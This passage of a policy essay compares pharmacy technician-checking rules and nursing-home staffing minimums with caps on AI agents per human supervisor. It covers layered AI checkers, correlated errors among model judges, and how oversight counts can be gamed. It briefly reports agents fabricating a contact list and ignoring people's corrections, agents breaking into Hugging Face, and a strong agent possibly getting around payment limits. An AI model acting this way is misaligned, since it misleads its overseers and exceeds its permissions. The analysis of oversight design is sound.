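### How states count the checkers

Tech-check-tech can greatly reduce the number of products a pharmacist verifies without changing the ratio of pharmacists to technicians. Suppose a pharmacist has four technicians, who fill 300 prescriptions a day. If all four fill bottles, the pharmacist verifies 300 products. If one of them becomes a checker and the pharmacist audits 5% of the products, the pharmacist verifies 15. The ratio is one to four in both cases. The pharmacist still has to judge all 300 prescriptions for clinical suitability, so the total workload falls by much less than the number of product checks.

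North Dakota's *Pharmacy Technician* rules allow four technicians per pharmacist, or five in pharmacies that don't deal directly with patients. The provision on technicians who check other technicians' work makes no exception for the checkers, so they count toward the limit. A pharmacist must review the process after any error.

Iowa settled on a different count, limiting only the technicians who check others' work. Its board first proposed a ratio of two technicians per pharmacist for any pharmacy that used technician checking, and about half of the public comments were about that ratio. The final version, in the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Technician product verification programs, ch 40*, took effect in June 2019. It allowed three checking technicians per pharmacist at any time, except in institutions such as hospitals. A pharmacist with three checkers, each verifying the work of four other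 technicians, would have had 15 technicians and still complied.

A pharmacist also had to recheck 1% of each checker's prescriptions every quarter, or 25 prescriptions if that was more. In 2025 Iowa replaced these requirements with a much shorter rule. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Technician product verification* (2025) requires barcode scanning, training and a quality assurance programme, but doesn't set a number of checkers or a share of prescriptions to recheck.

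Wisconsin made its pilot permanent and kept most of the conditions. The Wisconsin Legislature makes the supervising pharmacist responsible for the outcomes of product verification, although that pharmacist may see only one product in twenty. The law therefore treats a person who supervises checkers as supervising the work they check, but it is harder to say how much that person can know about the work.

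### A thousand agents under a cap of ten

Pharmacies have one layer of checkers. Software makes it easy to add more, an arrangement called tiered delegation. Suppose a supervisor oversees 10 checking agents, each of these oversees 10 more checkers, and each of those oversees 10 agents that do the work:

working agents = 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

This structure complies with a cap of ten direct subordinates, because nobody in it has more than that. A fourth layer would bring the number of working agents to 10,000, and a sixth would bring it to a million.

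Counting every descendant, as the last section suggested for subagents, gives 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents. That closes the loophole but gives the company an incentive to remove all the checkers, which would lower its count to 1,000. Leaving checkers out of the count would fix that, but then a company could lower its count by calling its working agents checkers. Iowa's method of counting only the checkers gives 110 and doesn't measure how much work they check.

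A cap on reviews has a different problem, because a supervisor can stay within it while seeing few of the agents' payments. If each of the 1,000 agents makes 6 payments an hour and each layer of checkers refers 5% of what it receives to the layer above, the first layer gets 6,000 payments an hour, the second gets 300, and the supervisor gets 15, which is within a limit of 15 reviews an hour. The supervisor never sees the other 5,985, and relies entirely on the checkers' judgement about what to refer to protect against a mistake among them.

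### What an audit can find

An audit is the usual way to find out whether the checkers are doing their job. Andreski and colleagues give the example of a technician who verifies 100 prescriptions in a day, of which a pharmacist audits 5. Suppose that 2 of the 100 are wrong and that the pharmacist always recognises an error. The first error has a 95 in 100 chance of being outside the sample, and the second then has a 94 in 99 chance:

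chance of finding at least one = 1 − (95/100 × 94/99) ≈ 9.8%

The pharmacist would have to audit 30 of the 100 to have a better than even chance of finding an error, and 78 to have a 95% chance.

Small audits are more useful over time. If the technician keeps making 2 errors a day, a pharmacist who audits 5 prescriptions daily has about an 87% chance of finding at least one error within 20 working days. By then, the technician will have passed 40 wrong prescriptions, and the audits will have caught 2 on average. So the audits can eventually identify a careless checker, but they can't protect most patients in the meantime.

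The qualifying test has similar limits. The Wisconsin pilot allowed technicians no more than two mistakes in 1,000 prescriptions. A technician whose true error rate is 0.4%, twice the allowed rate, has about a 24% chance of passing. Some small pharmacies needed months to get one technician through the test. The permanent rule from the Wisconsin Legislature shortened it to 500 prescriptions over at least five days and kept the 99.8% accuracy standard. The shorter test allows one mistake, and the same technician has about a 41% chance of passing it.

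A checker who approves everything without looking could pass the original test if the people filling the bottles made few enough errors. With one filling error per 1,000 prescriptions, that checker would pass about 92% of the time. The Wisconsin Legislature partly guards against this by requiring practice on planted errors, with at least two examples each of the wrong drug, wrong strength and wrong formulation.

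With 1,000 agents, even a 5% audit is too much for one supervisor. It would cover 300 of the 6,000 payments made each hour, and a supervisor with 42 usable minutes in that hour could audit only 10.

Suppose 1% of the payments are wrong, or 60 an hour, and the first layer of checkers looks at every payment and catches 90% of the errors. Six bad payments an hour get past it. What happens next depends on what the second layer does:

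| Second layer of checkers | Bad payments sent per hour |
|---|---|
| Rechecks every payment and catches 90% of the remaining errors | 0.6 |
| Audits 5% and catches 90% of the errors in its sample | About 5.7 |

An extra layer that only audits, as the pharmacists did in Wisconsin, would stop very few individual mistakes. In the second case, about 230 bad payments would go out in a 40-hour week, and a supervisor who audits 10 payments an hour would have about a one-in-three chance of finding even one of them.

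### AI checkers that make the same mistakes

The better figure of 0.6 bad payments an hour depends on the second layer catching 90% of the errors that the first layer missed. That is plausible if the two layers make unrelated mistakes. If they run on the same model and overlook the same things, the second layer might catch none of those errors, and bad payments would stay at 6 an hour.

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same provider. Reid and colleagues report that the research covered more than 350 models, and that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60%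 of the time.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges a panel of nine was worth, using a standard formula:

effective judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5. Of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one item. When the judges were either all right or all wrong, they were wrong about 15% of the time, so unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it seems.

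Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation, 0.21, in a panel of ten, which made the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. Buying a better checker from another supplier may therefore reduce errors but leave the remaining ones more alike.

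A different kind of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built specifically to make such judgements. Both kinds tended to make mistakes on the same cases, even in more capable versions. Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference answers. The comparison also included only two of the specialised models.

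These experiments mostly involved judging text or answers to questions, so the correlations could be quite different for payments. An altered bank account number is more clearly an error than a weak essay is. But agents also pass on mistakes when they work together. Reid and colleagues describe a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier agents' errors.

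They also describe a mistake that spread among agents from different companies. In a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet looked for the list and created an empty file named after it, which other agents treated as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be less likely to make this kind of mistake.

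### Which pharmacy conditions carry over

The ban on checking one's own work is the hardest condition to apply to agents. Maryland has it too, and it makes sense for people, because a second technician has different habits and may notice what the first one missed. Two instances of the same model would comply with the wording but may miss all the same errors. A rule for agents could require the checker to use a different model, as Reid and colleagues recommend considering, but the evidence on frontier models used as judges suggests that this would help less than using a second person.

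The qualifying test should work even better for AI checkers than for technicians. A company can run an AI checker on 10,000 cases overnight, many with planted errors, whereas a small pharmacy needed weeks to test one technician on 1,000. It can also pool the results of 100 identical checkers, which gives a much larger sample than any technician's record. But all 100 can also share the same fault. Wisconsin makes technicians requalify if they haven't verified anything for six months or if their accuracy over the past year drops below 99.8%. An AI checker would need a new test whenever its supplier changed the model, which could be every few weeks.

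Barcode scanning may be the most useful precedent. Iowa's 2019 rule required the pharmacy's software to check that the code on the stock container matched the code for the prescribed product, and only a pharmacist could override a mismatch. Scanning avoids the errors of judgement that two technicians might share, because it only compares codes. In the invoice department, ordinary software could compare the account number on each payment with the supplier's verified record and send every mismatch to a person. This wouldn't catch a fraudulent change to the record itself, so a person would also have to approve every change to the record.

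Pharmacies usually have another chance to catch a mistake after the final check. Montana requires at least one more check before a hospital patient gets the medicine, according to the Montana Board of Pharmacy's *Technician Check Technician Program*, and nurses often do it. In Wisconsin's community pharmacies, someone who isn't a pharmacist must be able to check that the pill is the right one, using its original packaging or a description. AI agents' work often has no such later check. A supplier will complain about being underpaid but may not report an overpayment, and a thief who receives a payment won't report it.

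The biggest difference between tech-check-tech and the structure with 1,000 agents is that the pharmacist remains involved with every prescription, while the supervisor has no contact with most payments. Technicians check that the bottle contains the right pills, but the pharmacist still decides whether the patient should take them. Tech-check-tech is therefore good evidence for delegating a narrow, well-defined check to a tested checker, but poor evidence for delegating all of supervision through several layers.

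Iowa's 2019 rule also stopped pharmacies from using the practice to cut pharmacists' hours on site, and required the time saved to go to clinical services. A company that gave its supervisor ten AI checkers would have no such obligation. It could fill the time saved by assigning the supervisor another department's agents, or replace the supervisor with someone paid less.

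## How substitution changes the count: nursing aides in place of nurses

A company that replaces an experienced supervisor with a trainee still complies with a cap of ten agents per supervisor, as long as the rule counts the trainee as a supervisor. It also complies if it replaces ten weak agents with ten strong ones. People disagree about whether a rule should allow these substitutions. Supporters of a head count can reply that it is easy to check because it treats unlike workers alike, while supporters of weighted counts expect companies to exploit any difference that a head count ignores.

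Nursing provides good evidence on this because many American rules have counted every hour of nursing work the same, whoever did it. Registered nurses have the most training, licensed practical nurses have less, and nursing aides, who mostly help people wash, dress and eat, have the least. Replacing licensed nurses with aides is called aide substitution.

### Patients per nurse and hours per resident

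Hospital laws tend to limit the number of patients per nurse. Oregon's limit for adult medical and surgical wards was set at five in 2024, with a drop to four on 1 June 2026, according to *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy* by AFT, a union whose members include nurses. A hospital can't meet this limit by hiring aides, because only nurses count, but the ratio also leaves out any help the aides give. *The Association between Nursing Skill Mix and Mortality* adds that the ratio assumes the nurses on a ward share the work equally.

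Nursing-home rules often use hours per resident day instead:

hours per resident day = hours worked by nursing staff in a day / number of residents

The Center for Medicare Advocacy reported in a 2017 review of these rules that nursing homes prefer requirements set in hours because they can schedule the hours flexibly, whereas residents' advocates find ratios easier to monitor. A home can also meet a daily total while staffing the night badly, so Arkansas and Delaware set standards that varied with the time of day. Some homes in states with standards for each shift responded by moving staff from days to nights and weekends.

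Suppose a nursing home has 100 residents and must provide 3.2 hours of care a day for each, or 320 hours in total. Bowblis, Brunt and colleagues (2023), in *Nursing Home Workforce Challenges*, put the median cost of an hour's work in 2021, with benefits, at $41.99 for a registered nurse, $32.29 for a practical nurse and $19.62 for an aide. If the home replaces 40 of its daily registered nurse hours with aide hours, it still reports 320 hours but saves 40 × $22.37, or about $895 a day and $327,000 a year.

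### What homes did when states raised the minimum

Min Chen and David Grabowski used data from 1996 to 2006 to study two states that raised their minimum nursing hours per resident. Ohio went from 1.6 hours to 2.75 in 2002. California went from 3.0 to 3.2 in 2000 and stopped counting each hour of a licensed nurse's work as two. After these changes, both states counted an hour of work the same for every grade of staff, which Chen and Grabowski called "remarkable". Total nursing hours per resident rose by about 5%, but registered nurses' hours fell while practical nurses' and aides' hours rose.

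California's change shows how much a weight can affect hiring. At 2021 wages, a practical nurse whose hours counted double would cost about $16 per counted hour, less than an aide. With equal weights, the aide is by far the cheapest. Wages were different in 2000, but double counting must have made nurses better value under the rule. Double counting also overstated the care, because a home that gave each resident one hour from a nurse and one from an aide could report 3.0 hours per resident.

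Not every home cut its nurses. The quarter of homes with the fewest staff hired more of every grade, while the best-staffed quarter kept their nurses and cut aides. Residents weren't clearly worse off. Inspectors found slightly more problems per home (8.6, up from 7.9), but the share of homes with a severe problem fell by 60%. Fewer residents had contractures (permanently stiffened joints), and four other measures of quality didn't change. Two states are too few to rule out other causes, but homes seem to have provided more care with a less skilled mix of staff.

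John Bowblis (2011) studied 17,552 homes across the country between 1999 and 2004. Higher minimums again increased total staffing, but the effect on the mix of staff depended on how much a home relied on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Homes that relied on it heavily took on more registered nurses. Homes that relied on it less reduced their licensed staff overall, although registered nurses' share stayed the same. Bowblis suggests that these homes hired aides because they couldn't raise their other income to cover the extra staff. Homes therefore often substitute aides when a minimum counts everyone alike, but they don't always do so.

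A study published in March 2026 covers a longer period and points to the same conclusion. Rachel Werner and colleagues followed nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states for 14 years, according to Penn LDI, the health economics institute that Werner directs. State minimums raised staffing without causing closures, and most of the additional staff were practical nurses and aides. This suggests that homes buy the cheaper hours first, although hiring more aides isn't the same as replacing nurses with them.

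### Cleaners, cooks and activities staff

Chen and Grabowski also found that homes cut the hours of housekeeping, food and activities staff after the minimums rose. In *Nursing Home Staffing Requirements and Input Substitution*, Bowblis and Hyer used national data from 1999 to 2004 to compare each home with itself as its state's requirements changed. They found that homes had fewer support staff of all three kinds when their state required more nursing staff. Support staff don't count toward the minimum, so cutting them is one way to pay for nursing staff who do.

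When an aide replaces a nurse, residents still receive the reported hours of care, though from someone with less training. But when an aide takes over a dismissed cleaner's work, the home reports hours of nursing that no resident received. If the home with 100 residents cut 30 hours of support staff time a day and had its aides do that work, it would still report 3.2 hours per resident but provide only 2.9. Separate minimums for nurses and aides wouldn't reveal the shortfall.

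Neither study tracked who did the work afterwards, and some of it may have stopped. Other research shows that nursing staff often do such work. *Toward More Inclusive Work Organizations by Redesigning Work* reports that in one nursing home's units for older people with psychiatric conditions, nurses and carers spent 245 hours a week, or 30% of their working time, on tasks that needed no healthcare qualification. *Patterns, Evidence, Gaps and Recommendations Across Studies of Non‐Nursing Tasks* includes hospital studies that attribute such work partly to a shortage of support staff. But these studies describe ordinary working days, so they can't show how much of this work results from a staffing rule.

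### Assistants in place of hospital nurses

Aiken and colleagues (2017) studied substitution in hospitals in Belgium, England, Finland, Ireland, Spain and Switzerland. According to the University of Southampton's *Replacing professional nurses with nursing assistants linked to heightened death risk* (2016), about 13,000 nurses in 243 hospitals reported how many patients, professional nurses and other carers were on their unit during their last shift. The researchers averaged these reports for each hospital and compared them with deaths among more than 275,500 surgical patients in 188 of the hospitals.

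Each increase of 10 percentage points in professional nurses' share of the staff was associated with 11% lower odds of death. The average hospital had six carers for every 25 patients, four of them professional nurses. Replacing one nurse with an assistant would lower the share from 67% to 50%, a drop of 16.7 points, so the odds of death would change by a factor of:

(1 / 0.89)^1.67 ≈ 1.21

The study's headline figure is a 21% increase. If the association were causal, this increase would raise the average death rate from 12.8 to about 15.4 per 1,000 discharges.

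The study can't establish cause and effect. Its data are cross-sectional, meaning that they compare different hospitals at one time, and hospitals with more professional nurses may also have better equipment or healthier patients. Aiken and colleagues adjusted for known differences, but not for those they hadn't measured. The staffing figures also depend on nurses remembering one shift correctly, and "assistant" covers people with very different training in the six countries.

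Peter Griffiths, a co-author, pointed out that England's National Health Service was planning to compare wards with a measure that did not distinguish registered nurses from untrained assistants. On that measure, a hospital that replaced a nurse with an assistant would look as well staffed as before.

A more recent American study by Karen Lasater and colleagues covers 2,676 hospitals and nearly 6.6 million Medicare patients (Danford, *Study*, 2024). A lower share of registered nurses predicted worse outcomes even with total nursing hours held constant (HealthDay, *Cutting Proportion of RNs on Care Teams Tied to Worse Outcomes*, 2024). Lasater and colleagues projected that a 10% cut in nurses' share at every hospital would cause 10,947 more deaths a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). This projection has the same weakness as the European figure, because it assumes that the lower share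 of nurses causes the difference in outcomes between hospitals.

AONL, an association of nurse leaders, argues that teams with a mix of staff let nurses concentrate on complex care. In a statement from the study's publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2024), Lasater objects that such "team nursing" really means replacing registered nurses with lower-paid workers. Both could be right, because adding an aide to a team of four nurses is different from replacing one of the nurses with an aide. A study that holds total hours constant tests only the effect of replacement.

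The best evidence on added aides comes from an English study that followed wards day by day for three years, which avoids comparing one hospital with another. According to the summary in *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, a patient's risk of death rose by 3% for each day on which the ward had fewer registered nurses than usual. The risk was also higher when there were few aides, which supports the managers' case, but it was higher when there were many aides too. Wards may have called in extra aides when patients were unusually frail, or aides may have been covering for missing nurses. Either way, adding aides to nurses seems to help up to a point.

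Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, studied 626,313 admissions and found that wards could reduce the added risk from low staffing by bringing in temporary staff, but couldn't eliminate it. An accurate count would therefore give temporary staff partial credit.

### Separate minimums for each grade

The usual fix is to set a minimum for each grade of staff as well as a total. The most ambitious attempt was *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024), a nursing-home rule from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. It required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. Any nursing staff could provide the other 0.48. Aides in training counted as aides, but people employed only to feed residents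 did not.

CMS first proposed the two grade minimums with no total. It added the total partly because a home might otherwise dismiss its practical nurses, who counted toward neither minimum, and replace them with cheaper staff. The table shows the cheapest way for a home with 100 residents to comply with each version at 2021 wages. It assumes that the home also meets the existing federal requirement to have a registered nurse for 8 hours a day and a licensed nurse for all 24.

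| Rule | Registered nurses' hours | Practical nurses' hours | Aides' hours | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 8 | 16 | 324 | $7,209 |
| Grade minimums only | 55 | 0 | 245 | $7,116 |
| Both | 55 | 0 | 293 | $8,058 |

The home can run almost entirely on aides if the rule sets only a total, or provide 48 fewer hours if there are only grade minimums. Setting both prevents these problems, but the cheapest way to comply still leaves out practical nurses, so the total protects them less than CMS hoped. A real home would probably keep some practical nurses for skilled work that aides aren't allowed to do.

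Real homes also don't all choose the cheapest mix. In KFF's *A Closer Look at the Final Nursing Facility Rule* (2024), nearly 60% of homes had enough total hours, but only 19% met all three minimums. So about two-thirds of the homes that met the total would have missed the minimum for at least one grade of staff. Only 30% of homes met the aide minimum, compared with 49% for registered nurses. Many homes must have been using practical nurses for hours that aides could have filled more cheaply, perhaps because they couldn't find enough aides.

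The rule was never properly tested. Two federal courts had already struck down the staffing minimums by July 2025, when Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) then removed them, effective 2 February 2026, and restored the older requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day. CMS now objected that the minimums did not vary with the local supply of workers or how sick the residents were. It also feared that rural and tribal homes would close.

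California gives some idea of what grade minimums do. In 2018, it raised its minimum for total hours from 3.2 to 3.5 and added a minimum of 2.4 for aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *DO MINIMUM STAFFING LEVELS IMPROVE NURSING HOME QUALITY?*, compared the state with neighbours that hadn't changed their rules. Homes added 0.184 hours in total, of which 0.15 came from aides, the grade with the new minimum. Only 3 of 13 measures of quality improved noticeably, and two of those results were statistically weak.

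Florida did the reverse in 2022. It cut the aide minimum from 2.5 hours to 2.0 and let other staff, such as feeding assistants, supply 0.6 hours of the 3.6-hour total. Peterson and Jester (2025), in *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes*, found that aides' hours fell from 2.55 per resident in April 2021 to 2.33 in October 2022, and that emergency visits and hospital stays rose. These changes can't all be attributed to the rule, because the comparison began a year before it changed and ran through the pandemic. But widening the definition of who counts let homes cut aides' hours and still meet the total.

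Another fix is to limit substitution directly. South Africa's standard for homes with frail residents requires about a third of the staff to be registered nurses but lets a lower grade of nurse fill half of those posts, according to *Nurse and caregiver skill mix, staffing levels, and staff allocation*.

### Whether AI may count as a nurse

If a rule on nursing hours counted software, a home with 100 residents could provide the 348 hours a day with 15 instances running around the clock, without touching a resident. A brief search in December 2026 found no law that expressly allows or forbids this. Washington State has come closest to forbidding it. Since 11 June 2026, only licensed humans there may call themselves nurses or provide nursing services, according to WSNA (2026), the state nurses' association. It would be hard to argue that software barred from providing nursing services could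 still supply nursing hours.

California's AB 1979 would ban healthcare organisations from using AI for work that needs a licensed professional's clinical judgement, according to the California Nurses Association (2026). KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the legislature passed a bill along these lines, sponsored by the association, in late August. In early September it was awaiting the governor's signature. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would prohibit staffing decisions that rely solely on AI. By contrast, the Arizona House of Representatives' *artificial intelligence; nursing tasks; pilot* (2026) proposed a pilot programme to develop and test AI for nursing tasks.

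These measures stop software from passing as a nurse but don't necessarily protect nurses' time. A hospital could comply with Washington's law and still use AI monitoring as a reason to give each nurse more patients, unless a separate rule limited the number of patients per nurse.

### Minimum supervisors and maximum agents

A cap of ten agents per supervisor also sets a minimum number of supervisors for any given number of agents, and the nursing evidence applies most directly to that minimum. The invoice department's 39 instances would require four supervisors, and the company would be tempted to hire the four cheapest people who fit the definition. Four trainees would satisfy the rule and two experienced accountants would not, even though the accountants might catch more mistakes.

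A grade minimum would help here too. The rule could require at least one of the four to be qualified to approve changes to suppliers' bank details. Not every reviewer would have to be an accountant, since pharmacy technicians do well at narrow checks they have trained for. Nurses' work is broader. A nurse who helps a patient wash may also notice that the patient has become confused, which someone with less training could miss. A supervisor's job is closer to nursing the more it depends on noticing things nobody listed in advance.

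A required minimum of nursing hours encourages a nursing home to look for the cheapest hours that count, whereas a cap on agents encourages a company to use stronger models. If the company can run only ten agents per supervisor, and a cheap, weak model counts the same as a strong one, it has a reason to choose the strong one.

A cap would also reverse the effect on uncounted work. Nursing homes cut cleaners because their hours didn't count toward the minimum, but a company would send more work to uncounted software because it doesn't count toward the maximum. Under the definition Reid and colleagues use, an agent works in a loop, so a scheduled program that passes each invoice to a model once, takes the answer and sends the payment isn't an agent. The department could move its routine payments to programs like this and report fewer agents.

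Pharmacy ratios similarly leave out clerks, but a clerk who began filling prescriptions would be doing a technician's job. The payment program would be doing an agent's job without being called an agent. The agents still counted would get the invoices the program couldn't handle, so each might need more of the supervisor's attention than before.

A rule could avoid this by counting any software in which a model's output determines whether money moves, whatever the supplier calls it. That would include the payment program but not a standing order, which pays the same amount every month without a model.

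### Weak and strong agents

Weighting agents by ability, as a nursing rule might weight its grades, is harder than it sounds. Suppose a weak agent gets 5 of every 100 invoices wrong, a strong one gets 1 wrong, and each mistake takes 6 minutes to correct. The weak agent's work then needs 30 minutes of correction per 100 invoices and the strong one's needs 6, so by that measure a weak agent should count as five strong ones.

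Counting agents by potential harm could have the opposite effect. One strong agent might count as several weak ones, even though it makes fewer mistakes. A weak agent that misreads an invoice may pay the wrong amount. A strong agent with access to the same computer might also find a way to change the payment limit, and its mistakes may look more plausible to the person checking them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed considerable skill to do it.

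This conflict is smaller in nursing. A registered nurse can also do more harm than an aide, for example by giving the wrong drug, but the law allows nurses to give drugs only after they have trained and qualified, so permission goes with tested competence. A company, however, can give any model permission to pay suppliers, whether or not anyone has tested it.

Permissions are easier to grade than ability, because an inspector can look them up. A cap might allow each supervisor ten agents that can only read records but two that can send payments. It would also need an overall limit, because a supervisor with ten of one kind and two of the other has twelve agents to watch. CMS combined its grade minimums with a total for the same reason. Grading by permission works only while agents stay within their permissions, and a strong agent is more likely than a weak one to get around them.
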